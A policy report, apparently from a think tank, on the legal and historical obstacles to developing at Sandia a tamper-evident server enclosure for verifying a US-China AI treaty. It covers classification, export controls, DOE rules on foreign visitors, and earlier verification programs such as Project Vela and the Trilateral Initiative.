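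A rival state would run its own tests on the enclosure before relying on it, no matter who paid for the American tests. The United States might be less careful with a design from its own laboratory. It would also rely on that design in the rival's data centers, so a weakness that an American company had kept out of the tests could help the rival cheat.

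## Classification and limits on foreign nationals

To test the enclosure themselves, a rival state's engineers would want drawings, spare copies to attack and time with its designers. Sandia bars most Chinese and Russian citizens from all but its public areas, and its staff cannot publish technical work until reviewers approve it.

Classification and export rules control what laboratory staff may tell foreigners. Separate rules control which visitors they may admit, so Sandia might still be unable to let a Chinese engineer watch a test of the enclosure even if it had published every drawing of it.

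### Three kinds of protected information

Restricted Data has the strictest rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that the Department of Energy (DOE) has declassified. This information is classified from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it, and stays classified until DOE declassifies it. DOE and the Department of Defense can jointly move information about the military use of weapons, such as where they are stored, to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. In a 2018 revision of its rules, DOE set out who can move this information back to the Restricted Data category.

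Ordinary national security information becomes classified only when an official decides that releasing it could damage national security. A 2009 executive order lists the eligible subjects, which include intelligence methods and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. If any part of the enclosure project became classified, it would probably be because it fell under one of those two subjects.

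Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It includes export-controlled data, companies' proprietary information and some details of security at nuclear sites. The Department of Energy narrowed its rules for these security details in *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), partly because staff had been able to apply the earlier rules too broadly.

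An enclosure for AI servers contains no Restricted Data, but a version for warheads might if its engineers needed to know a real weapon's shape or the radiation it gives off. A nuclear use makes the enclosure easier for NNSA to fund but could also bring Restricted Data into the project. The safest arrangement would be to give the warhead version its own task and documents, and preferably its own engineers.

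### What is secret about warhead verification

Much of the knowledge behind warhead verification is already public. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, and the host wants to hide how the warhead works. In the general solution, which laboratories have published, a detector measures the radiation and sends the result through an "information barrier", electronics that show the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA jointly developed such equipment between 1996 and 2002. Researchers without access to weapons data have also contributed. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* for comparing a warhead with a trusted reference without recording anything about its design.

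Most of the secret information is data from real weapons, such as a warhead's detailed radiation spectrum, the mass and composition of its plutonium, and its geometry. Agencies also withhold information about known weaknesses in seals they still use.

The same division could work for the enclosure, because a good seal does not need a secret design. Around the end of the Cold War, Sandia developed a treaty tag made of reflective particles scattered through a clear coating. The tag is secure even though anyone can learn how it works, because the random pattern of particles on each tag is hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they install the tag and later check the tag against the photograph. Drawings of an enclosure with a similar coating could be public, and both governments could keep copies of the photographs.

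### Review before publication

A Sandia engineer who wants to publish a paper or give a talk first submits it for review. A trained employee called a derivative classifier compares it with classification guides, which list classified facts and their classification levels. Other reviewers look for export-controlled data, patentable inventions and information that belongs to a company. If everyone approves, the laboratory gives the document a release number. If the guides do not cover the subject, the question goes to the laboratory's classification officer and may go on to DOE headquarters.

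Tamper-evident boxes for AI servers are new, so existing classification guides may not cover them well. The sponsor should ask for classification guidance in the first few months, before anyone has found an embarrassing weakness. The guidance could allow the team to publish the dimensions, materials, cooling results and test procedures. It could restrict information about attacks that still work and anything learned from intelligence about foreign methods. The team might be able to publish an attack once it had fixed the weakness.

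Guidance would also help in meetings with foreign engineers. Suppose a Chinese engineer asks whether someone could insert a tool through the coolant line, and a Sandia engineer knows of a classified attack that uses this route. Without an agreed answer, the Sandia engineer would have to refuse to comment, and the visitor could infer from the refusal that such an attack might exist.

The team could not decide on its own to share classified results with China. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.1* (2004) requires an approved international agreement or treaty before visiting foreign nationals can receive classified information. Even with a treaty, the intelligence agencies would probably object to showing a rival which of its own methods had worked.

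### Export controls on chips and on conversations

The Commerce Department requires a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and it revises the rules often. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule to close a loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A three-year project would have to check the rules repeatedly, especially before sending any hardware abroad.

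A conversation can also count as an export. If an engineer in New Mexico gives controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen, the law treats it as a "deemed export" to China, even if neither of them leaves the country. The same is true if the engineer lets the visitor inspect equipment and the inspection reveals controlled technology. US citizens and permanent residents can receive the information without a license.

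The restrictions cover information needed to develop, produce or, in some cases, use a controlled item. Just seeing an accelerator usually would not reveal how to make one. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the special limits on the most advanced AI chips, but other controls on processor technology still applied. A lawyer would therefore have to check each type of document and each planned demonstration.

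The controls do not cover most published information or the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose results the researchers intend and are free to publish. A public enclosure design could qualify for an exception, but a company's private data would not. A project could lose the fundamental research exception if its sponsor reserved the right to block publication.

China's choice of counterpart could also bring in export controls. The obvious partner for Sandia is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons and has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist, since 1997. Sending the academy even an empty steel box would generally require a license, although Sandia could still publish the drawings.

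### The chip makers' secrets

The enclosure team needs some information that only a chip maker has. For the box itself, the team might need only the heat output, dimensions, coolant flow and connector positions, much of which is in product manuals. Attaching the monitoring devices inside the box requires more information, which might include details of internal data links, firmware and the test ports that engineers use to diagnose faults.

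A company would normally share such details only under a nondisclosure agreement, which would keep them from competitors as well as from China. The company would also worry that the attackers, besides finding flaws in the box that matter to a treaty, might find a flaw in the accelerator that could affect every customer who owns one.

China would have the same concerns. Its declared data centers would contain Chinese chips as well as American ones, so the enclosure would have to fit hardware from companies such as Huawei. Those companies have little reason to send their board designs to an American weapons laboratory.

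The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on a public specification for the space inside the box, covering the maximum dimensions, heat load, coolant connections and location of the monitoring devices. Each chip maker could then adapt its server trays in private. During development, the team could use dummy boards fitted with heaters. Some tests would still need real accelerators, but the people studying hinges, coatings and coolant seals would not need to see a chip maker's confidential drawings.

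### DOE's rules on foreign access

DOE applies its own checks to unclassified work. The current rules are in its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), Order 142.3C, which replaced a 2021 version on March 31. They cover remote access to DOE's information and technology as well as site visits, so a video call can require approval.

For a Chinese engineer, the host enters a request in a central database and attaches a long questionnaire. The questionnaire covers whether the engineer has received money from a "Country of Risk" government in the past seven years, has served in its military or intelligence services, or has close relatives who work for it. Most engineers on a Chinese treaty delegation would have to answer yes at least once. Counterintelligence staff then arrange checks with other agencies. Approval can last up to two years.

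The order recommends submitting a request 45 days ahead. Berkeley Lab (2026), a DOE laboratory outside NNSA, tells hosts to allow 60 days for visitors from sensitive countries and reports that many reviews take nearly that long. The lab cannot speed up these reviews, and its approval does not carry over to other laboratories.

If a Chinese engineer's visit involved a restricted technology, it would also need an under secretary's approval, as a Chinese-funded project would, and the team would have to explain how the visit benefited the United States. DOE lists these technologies in a "risk matrix" of emerging fields that have no other legal protection. An under secretary can also approve a whole category of visits supported by an agreement between governments. A treaty program should ask for category approval, because otherwise each engineer would need a separate high-level decision.

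The Department of Energy exempts several kinds of exchange from the order:

- unclassified events and activities outside the United States;
- public events, on or off DOE sites;
- information that is already public or that the laboratory has documented it will publish, unless the subject is sensitive;
- information that partners in a DOE-sponsored international project have agreed to share under a formal agreement;
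- remote exchanges, involving DOE headquarters programs and the staff who support them, that directly support nonproliferation or counterterrorism work.

The exemption for published information would cover most of the enclosure's design. The Department of Energy (DOE) explained in answers about its previous order, *DOE O 142.3B Chg 1 (LtdChg), Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, that limiting access to material serves no purpose once everyone can read it. But DOE's definition of a sensitive subject includes export-controlled topics and information about the weaknesses of computer systems. The attack results could easily fall under that definition, so a plan to publish them later would not be enough to allow sharing them with a Chinese visitor now.

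### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Since April 15, 2025, Section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of NNSA laboratories, nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. The ban does not apply to people who are also US citizens or permanent residents (Ambrose, 2024). The Biden administration had opposed an earlier House version that covered only China and Russia, arguing that DOE already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024).

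The ban is now at 10 U.S.C. § 6222. Congress moved it there from title 50 in December 2025, along with the other nuclear defense laws, with only minor formatting changes. The restrictions had been in force for eight months when The Washington Times (2025) described them as new.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary must certify to Congress that:

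- admitting the person is in the national security interest of the United States;
- the person will not receive classified information or Restricted Data;
- DOE has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- a background review found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of a banned country.

The last condition covers only unreported ties. China would probably send engineers from its military or its weapons laboratories, and the condition would not automatically exclude them if they declared those ties. There seems to be no public count of the waivers the Secretary has granted.

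Two exceptions in the law might apply to work on the enclosure. The law does not limit DOE's authority to admit people for nonproliferation exchanges under a treaty or another binding agreement. But it is unclear whether an AI treaty would count as nonproliferation, and engineers would want to test the enclosure before a treaty existed. The law also exempts facilities, or parts of them, that NNSA does not fund or use for its missions. If the State Department paid for a separate test room at Sandia, DOE's lawyers could argue that the room was exempt. But that argument would conflict with any claim by the project that the enclosure supports NNSA's nuclear mission.

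DOE's order is stricter than the law. It describes the ban as "absolute" for any non-public facility at the three NNSA laboratories and mentions only the waiver, omitting the law's exception for work unrelated to NNSA. Staff who control access will follow the order, so a sponsor that wanted to use an exception would need either a written ruling from NNSA's lawyers or a change to the order, which DOE could make without Congress.

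Some members of Congress want a much wider ban. The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act would cover all 17 DOE laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries, according to Kredo's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Visitors would need clearance from DOE and the FBI, and Congress would have to receive notice of each waiver within 30 days. Senators introduced a version in March 2025, but Democrats on the energy committee were blocking it in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026).

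In January 2026, a group of Republican senators asked DOE to deny Chinese nationals access to every laboratory's sites, information and technology without waiting for a law (Office of Senator James Lankford, *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*). Such a policy could stop an exchange of unpublished enclosure data even if the meeting took place outside the laboratories.

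### Espionage and the cost of exclusion

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources publicly heard the case for these limits in February 2025 (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). Paul Dabbar, who ran DOE's science programs in the first Trump administration, testified that the department had found people at its laboratories who were also working for China. He said one case included joint nuclear weapons work. He also described Chinese employees who took inventions home to commercialize, and a Chinese national who used a job at a DOE laboratory to get into an important quantum project at another federal agency. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence official, stressed that Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over information even if they do not want to.

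Senator Mike Lee added that former DOE researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles, earth-penetrating warheads and submarines. His examples resemble those in a 2022 report by the company Strider Technologies, which counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China. The United States loses when scientists take valuable experience home, but they haven't necessarily stolen anything.

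The public evidence is hard to weigh because the witnesses gave few names or dates in their oral testimony, none still worked at DOE, and Senator Martin Heinrich complained that some of the claims could not be answered outside a classified setting. It is reasonable to conclude that China has repeatedly targeted the laboratories, but the hearing does not show how often visitors stole anything or whether short supervised visits were riskier than long appointments.

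The available visitor figures all cover the whole laboratory system, so they show little about the three laboratories where the ban applies. Senator Tom Cotton told the hearing that about 8,000 of 40,000 foreign visitors in one year were Chinese or Russian. The Washington Free Beacon cited a count of 28,028 Chinese nationals over the three years to August 2024, while MeriTalk reported that DOE approved 3,200 for access in fiscal 2024. A release from Senator Mike Lee's office gave DOE figures for fiscal 2025 of about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Some of these figures probably count people and others count visits.

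Geraldine Richmond, who held Dabbar's old responsibilities in the Biden administration, agreed that China was a serious threat but warned the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources about the harm of excluding foreign scientists. She testified that 60 percent of computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Among Chinese graduates, 88 percent were still in the country after five years and 81 percent after ten. She also feared that rivals would easily recruit scientists who lost their jobs under section 3112, perhaps close to a thousand people by her rough recollection. Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a scientist who returned to China after losing his US clearance and helped start its missile program, apparently a reference to Qian Xuesen.

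Dabbar's answer was to ban access by default and allow waivers for valuable people. This approach would work better for a famous physicist, whose value officials can recognize, than for a graduate student who might later become one.

Neither argument applies well to the enclosure. A treaty engineer would come for a few days, under escort, to look at one piece of equipment that the United States wanted China to understand. That engineer would have much less chance to steal secrets than an employee with years of access, and would not join the American workforce. The main harm in excluding the engineer would be that China would not trust the treaty device.

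### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons laboratories have worked together on verification before. From the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met counterparts from the China Academy of Engineering Physics and other institutes to discuss arms control monitoring and the protection of nuclear material. In Beijing in July 1998, the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The subject was unclassified and useful to both governments, and much of the cooperation took place in China.

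It ended within about a year. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on several US nuclear warheads, and it published a declassified report in May 1999. The political reaction made contact with Chinese weapons scientists almost impossible to defend. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month also damaged relations. The two countries later cooperated on civilian nuclear security, including a training center that opened near Beijing in 2016, but exchanges between their weapons laboratories did not resume in their earlier form.

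Experts disagreed about how much China had gained. US intelligence officials concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably helped China develop its weapons faster. They also listed contacts with scientists, conferences, published material and China's own research as sources, but could not determine how much each had contributed. Stanford scholars argued, in an assessment edited by the former Livermore director Michael May, that the Cox Report contained errors and unsupported conclusions.

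The committee dated the thefts from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, so many happened before the exchanges began. The main accusation concerned warhead designs, which a demonstration of equipment for protecting nuclear material would not involve. The program suffered anyway, because the same laboratories worked on both weapons and material protection, and few members of Congress wanted to defend the distinction. Still, suspicion of the exchanges had some basis, because the intelligence assessment listed contacts between scientists among China's sources.

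Congress responded in October 1999 with the fiscal 2000 defense authorization act, which created NNSA, required background reviews for laboratory visitors from sensitive countries and temporarily stopped most of their visits. Section 3112 amends that visitor law to require a waiver for nearly all Chinese scientists at the NNSA laboratories, whom DOE could admit after a review under the 1999 law.

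A spy case in an unrelated part of Sandia could also end an enclosure project, even if every engineer on it had followed the rules. The project would be easier to defend if the joint work took place away from the laboratory, if the staff who met Chinese engineers were not currently working on weapons, and if the relevant committees in Congress knew about the meetings in advance.

### Which steps need clearances

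Most of the enclosure project could be open. Engineers could survey commercial seals and treaty seals with published designs, design the box, test the cooling with heaters and publish the drawings without a security clearance or a chip maker's trade secrets. Practicing repairs in a working data center would also be unclassified, but it would have to be confidential because the operator would not want outsiders to learn about its customers or security.

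Work on the monitoring devices would be more restricted. The team would need the chip maker's permission and an export-control plan, and might have to withhold particular documents from some foreign colleagues.

The two people assigned full time to trying to break in would need clearances if they used intelligence about foreign methods or worked on seals that protect US nuclear sites. They would keep their reports in a classified system and tell the designers only what to change. Even those changes could reveal a weakness, since a sudden redesign of the coolant fittings would suggest that the testers had broken in there. The team could make such weaknesses harder to infer by releasing design changes in batches.

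### Where Chinese engineers could join a test

The table compares possible locations for a two-week joint test, assuming the open design is finished and the two governments have agreed to the test, but no treaty is in force yet.

| Location | Section 3112 | DOE access order | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, inside the fence | Bars entry without a waiver | Applies | Deemed-export rules apply |
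| Rented building off Sandia's land | Probably does not apply | Applies to unpublished DOE information | Deemed-export rules apply |
| US university | Does not apply | Applies if DOE's contract requires it | Fundamental research is exempt |
| Third country | Does not apply | Exempts unclassified activities | Rules on exports and re-exports apply |

Sandia is the hardest laboratory to use because every Chinese engineer would need a waiver and opponents would find the test easy to criticize. DOE could use a laboratory outside NNSA, such as Oak Ridge, where section 3112 does not apply. The access review would still apply there, though, and the GATE Act would mostly rule out that option.

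A rented off-site building would more clearly avoid the ban, because section 3112 covers facilities on laboratory sites. It should not be a building that Sandia already uses. Berkeley Lab exempts off-site events from the access rules but applies them to its own off-site buildings. Wherever they worked, Sandia staff could still need DOE's approval to share unpublished knowledge. If they published the design and test plan first, much less would need approval.

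A university is used to foreign researchers and open publication. It could also test the enclosure independently, which might make the result more credible to China. But a subcontract from Sandia could bring DOE's access rules onto the campus. In late 2017, DOE began exempting universities doing fundamental research away from its facilities, but it revoked the exemption in December 2019, according to Berkeley Lab's export-control guidance. The current order requires laboratory contractors to pass its requirements on to subcontractors where necessary. A foundation could avoid this by funding the university directly and having it build the enclosure from Sandia's published drawings, but the university would then get little help from Sandia.

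A third country looks best for the first joint test. DOE's order exempts unclassified activities abroad, section 3112 does not apply, and neither side would have to send its engineers to the other's country. China would accept a neutral country more easily than New Mexico. Holding the test in Beijing would be lawful on the same basis, as it was for the 1998 demonstration, but Sandia's staff would face greater counterintelligence risks there. American and Soviet scientists went further in 1988, when they measured nuclear tests at each other's test sites, but they had an agreement between their governments.

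Export controls would still apply to a test held abroad. Shipping real accelerators could require a license, as could showing controlled technology to Chinese engineers in the host country. The first test should therefore use dummy boards and published information. Sandia would still need a ruling on the enclosure itself and DOE approval for its employees' travel.

The teams could also avoid sharing their best attacks. Sandia might bring 20 identical enclosures. Each side would choose five at random to take home, which would make it harder for Sandia to give China specially prepared copies. The engineers would use the other ten together to practice installation, repairs and inspections. Each government could then attack its own copies in secret and report only whether it wanted the design changed. Sending five enclosures to China would probably need its own export decision, and would certainly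 need a license if they went to the weapons academy.

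## How earlier verification programs were commissioned

Before Sandia's engineers could test an enclosure with Chinese colleagues, someone in Washington would have to order and fund the work. The United States has commissioned verification research several times since the 1950s. Two of those programs, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment, helped monitor treaties that entered into force. A third, the Trilateral Initiative with Russia and the IAEA, produced working prototypes that have never been used under a treaty.

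### Project Vela

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a fairly simple network for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. American test data from August and September soon undermined the plan, because explosions underground and at high altitude were harder to detect than the scientists had assumed. The State Department suggested studying the underground problem, and on December 28 President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to do so. A second panel, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, studied explosions in space. Both panels called for intensive research.

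Killian met senior officials from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1959 to decide who should run the program. The commission, a forerunner of DOE, owned the weapons laboratories and was the obvious technical choice, but some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing, so the Pentagon got the job. On September 2 the Pentagon assigned the program to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research office created the year before. ARPA signed its first order, number 102, a few weeks later, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The money went to the Air Force because ARPA had a small staff and relied on the military services to manage contracts.

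ARPA funded the first year without waiting for Congress to create a budget line, using about $8 million from Pentagon emergency funds and other programs. About $40 million followed for fiscal 1961. The $8 million would be roughly $90 million in 2026 prices, enough to pay the eight-person enclosure team for more than 20 years.

Eisenhower took a personal interest in the program. His aides told the agencies that he wanted better detection and would not be satisfied with a study of why detection was difficult. He also supported letting the Soviet Union see the results. Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, had authority to look for bottlenecks in the program, which helped because ARPA had little power over other agencies.

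The laboratories had begun work on satellite detection slightly earlier. After the Panofsky panel reported, the Atomic Energy Commission asked each of its weapons laboratories to study how to detect explosions from satellites, and Sandia set up a group in August 1959, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). ARPA's program absorbed this work later that year. The Pentagon's research chief, Herbert York, expected satellites to be expensive and thought it absurd to worry about Soviet tests behind the moon. The Secretary of Defense approved a modest satellite program only at the end of 1960.

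ARPA and the Air Force shared the satellite work with the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research*, by two Air Force officers, Axtell and Potter (1965). ARPA and the Air Force were responsible for the spacecraft, which TRW built. The commission supplied radiation detectors from Los Alamos and electronics from Sandia, while Livermore did conceptual studies. A small group drawn from the laboratories, ARPA and the Air Force could settle major design questions immediately, without sending them up two chains of command. The original contract was for 10 satellites at a cost of $15 million, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Commemorates 50th Anniversary of First Vela Launch*. That price probably excluded the detectors, since the commission provided them to the contractor.

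The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force on October 10, 1963, and the first two satellites were launched six days later. The timing was partly luck. The program had begun during a voluntary pause in testing, and it continued after the Soviet Union ended the pause in 1961. If the United States had waited for the treaty text in August 1963 and then taken as long to build the satellites as it did, the first launch would have come in mid-1966.

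Most of ARPA's original Vela tasks concerned underground tests, which the 1963 treaty left legal. By 1970 the government had spent $202 million on seismology. That work became more directly useful after the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons.

The 1974 treaty did not bring seismologists more money. The National Research Council put ARPA's seismic research budget at $31 million in 1970, $10 million in 1974 and $8 million in 1979, when the United States was negotiating a comprehensive test ban. The budget rose to $18 million by 1982, after those talks had stopped. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real decline in the 1970s was steeper.

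### The Joint Verification Experiment

Neither superpower ratified the 1974 treaty for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the size of each other's explosions. In 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two sides agreed to compare their methods on two nuclear explosions, one in each country.

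Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to design and conduct the experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). A Soviet delegation visited Nevada the next month and toured a Los Alamos instrument trailer there. The two foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in 1988, in time for explosions in Nevada on August 17 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14, about nine months after the summit.

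DOE ran the Nevada explosion and presumably paid for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the manager of DOE's Nevada office put the cost at $25 million. He called that fairly inexpensive, since DOE conducted 15 to 20 other tests a year there at $10 million to $60 million each. The experiment was therefore a modest addition to a large program that already had crews, drilling rigs and a budget.

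It also did not require an invention, because American negotiators already had a preferred measuring method. In his statement after the second explosion, also at the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan concluded that the Soviet Union should now accept routine use of that method. The laboratories had to demonstrate a method that worked. A summit could not produce an AI enclosure in nine months in the same way, because Sandia would first have to find out whether the design was possible.

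According to the center's *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison allowed the two sides to agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

### Warhead research and the Trilateral Initiative

The 1974 treaty limited explosions, and other agreements required counts of missiles and bombers. By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads, but no treaty let either side check what happened to them.

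On September 17, 1996, US Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, Russian atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov and IAEA Director General Hans Blix announced the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted a system that would let the IAEA monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons without learning any weapon secrets. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA office responsible for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the agency's normal inspections could not do this because much of the material was still in classified forms.

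The initiative moved quickly at first. By early November, Russian and IAEA officials were visiting Hanford, Rocky Flats and other DOE sites to see monitoring equipment. Los Alamos and Livermore worked with Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov, and in August 2000 Los Alamos demonstrated a prototype to Russian specialists. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, counts 98 joint events over six years. The total cost does not seem to be public. DOE presumably paid for most of the American work, since its secretary had made the commitment and its laboratories did the research.

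The initiative ended in 2002 with a model verification agreement that Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think could still serve as the basis for real ones, but neither country had placed any weapons material under it. One likely reason is that the project's sponsors, O'Leary, Blix and Mikhailov, had all left office by the spring of 1998. Their successors kept the technical work going for another four years. Such work can continue on routine approvals, but someone senior has to take a political risk to open a weapons storage site to inspectors.

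Other warhead research of the period had a similar outcome. DOE studied ways to monitor dismantlement in 1996 and 1997, and in March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their next strategic arms treaty should include measures on destroying warheads, but they never concluded that treaty. The monitoring that the two countries did agree on covered parts of their weapons complexes but not warhead facilities, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The US-China laboratory exchanges of the same decade also ended without a treaty.

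Governments have continued to sponsor this research with no negotiation in sight. In February 2008 Britain's defense minister, Des Browne, invited the weapons laboratories of the United States, Russia, China and France to a technical conference on verifying disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Such an invitation requires little of a government and commits nobody to inspections, which may be why a government can issue one so long before a treaty.

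### Money after a signature

In August 1995 President Clinton promised to continue research on monitoring as one of the safeguards that would accompany a comprehensive test ban. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, a week before fiscal 1997 began. DOE's budget for research on monitoring the treaty in that fiscal year was $69.6 million, spread across four national laboratories.

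According to the National Research Council's breakdown, satellite systems received $45.1 million, or 65 percent of the total, seismic methods $11.6 million, and equipment for on-site inspections $0.2 million. Even after a treaty had been signed, most of the money went to tools that the United States can use without another country's permission. This suggests that the enclosure, which would need that permission, may be hard to fund.

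Federal support for basic and applied research on test-ban monitoring by researchers outside the laboratories fell from about $12 million a year in fiscal 1995 and 1996 to $8.8 million in fiscal 1997, the year after the signing. The work now had to cover radioactive particles and sound waves in the ocean and air as well as seismic signals.

The State Department was a small customer for some of this research. In fiscal 1995, seven government organizations jointly funded an $11.3 million program at an Air Force laboratory. State contributed $0.6 million and DOE $3.67 million, the largest share. The next year State contributed nothing. The program shows that State can help pay for verification research without owning a laboratory, but it needed other agencies' funding to survive.

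### What started each program

| Program | Who asked for it | Who paid | Known cost | US laboratories | Money and the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela | White House, after a State Department suggestion | ARPA and the Atomic Energy Commission | About $8 million in the first year, and $202 million for seismology before 1970 | Los Alamos, Sandia, Livermore | Four years before the 1963 treaty |
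| Joint Verification Experiment | Reagan and Gorbachev | Presumably DOE | $25 million for the Nevada explosion | Los Alamos and other weapons laboratory specialists | After signature in 1974, before entry into force in 1990 |
| Trilateral Initiative | US and Russian ministers and the head of the IAEA | Presumably DOE, for most US work | Not public | Los Alamos, Livermore | No treaty followed |
| Comprehensive test ban research, fiscal 1997 | Clinton | DOE | $69.6 million for the year | Four DOE laboratories | After signature, but the treaty has never entered into force |

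A president or minister wanted the work in all four cases, so a good proposal from engineers was probably never enough by itself. Sandia's 1959 satellite group is the closest to an exception because it started before ARPA had the program, but the laboratory's own sponsor had asked for it.

Verification programs could begin before a treaty was in place. Vela began while governments were negotiating a test ban and monitoring was a known obstacle, so American officials had reason to want answers soon. The Joint Verification Experiment also addressed a specific dispute that was holding up an agreement. The Trilateral Initiative had high-level support at the start, but no binding limit on warheads depended on its success. Four programs are too few to establish a rule, and ARPA's seismic budget shows that research funding can fall during negotiations and rise without them. Still, active negotiations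 with a monitoring problem seem to be the best predictor that verification equipment will be used.

The enclosure currently looks more like the Trilateral Initiative than Vela, though it has no equivalent of the three senior officials who launched the Initiative. No two governments are negotiating limits on AI training that would require sealed hardware. If such negotiations began, Vela would be the better model, because its sponsors found money within months and assigned the work to an agency that did not oppose the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories still built the detectors. A sponsor for the enclosure could likewise use Sandia's skills without giving Sandia's parent agency control of the program.

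### Whether to begin before there is a deal

Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, recommended early technical work in September 2026 but do not expect it to be enough on its own. Although they accept that the available technology has limited what nuclear treaties could verify, they expect domestic and international politics to remain the main obstacle. They think even the best technical work must still be turned into a diplomatic agreement and then a lasting institution. They therefore want technical advisers brought together early, and propose an exchange among verification experts.

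The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, gives a different account of the nuclear history. It argues that rivals could not agree on limits until they had built the means to check them, so verification technology is now urgent for AI. The two accounts lead to the same advice but different expectations. A successful enclosure might bring an agreement closer if technology was the main obstacle, but it could go unused for decades if politics was.

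The record supports Panda and McKeon more than the center, though not completely. The Trilateral Initiative had prototypes but no agreement. In the 1963 talks on a comprehensive test ban, there was a real technical gap, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But inspections could also provide cover for spying, as Daley points out, and a better seismometer would not have removed that worry.

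The case against starting early is that engineers without a treaty text may solve the wrong problem. Panda and McKeon's own examples support this argument. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had extremely intrusive access, whereas the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban works entirely from a distance. An engineer who prepared for one would have little to offer the other. Vela's sponsors made a similar mistake when they concentrated on underground tests, which diplomats then left out of the 1963 treaty.

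The Trilateral Initiative had a subtler version of the problem. Shea (2001) observed in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that inspecting surplus weapons material could serve different purposes depending on when inspections began and how much they covered. Engineers who can build a device to measure plutonium cannot decide for their governments whether inspectors should see the plutonium before or after the host has removed its secret features. For AI, the equivalent choices include how many chips to put in each box, who may open it for repairs and how often inspectors return.

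There is also a diplomatic risk, because a government that has spent years on a design will want its rival to accept it, as Washington did with its preferred method in 1988. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably see a finished American enclosure as a demand and ask for changes that cost more than starting again.

These objections are persuasive against building a finished product early, but much less so against early research. Almost any agreement that put sealed monitors in data centers would need a tamper-evident box that did not overheat the chips. Vela's seismology also found uses later, although its first treaty did not use it. That is a reason to continue research between negotiations, as the National Academies recommended for warhead verification.

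Waiting for a treaty text could also mean waiting indefinitely. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based system with three major nuclear powers, and has started a project to find AI-related measures that Beijing and different American leaders might accept. Some of these measures might be less formal than a treaty and agreed faster, which would leave engineers less time.

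The sponsor could reduce the risk by first asking diplomats to write three or four short, hypothetical agreements. Sandia could spend the first year or so, and about $4 million, on what they all required. It would leave open the number of chips per box and the rules for repairs until the sponsor had some idea which kind of agreement was possible. If there was still no sign of an agreement by the third year, the sponsor could stop before paying for full prototypes and keep the test data.

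## What the State Department would have to do

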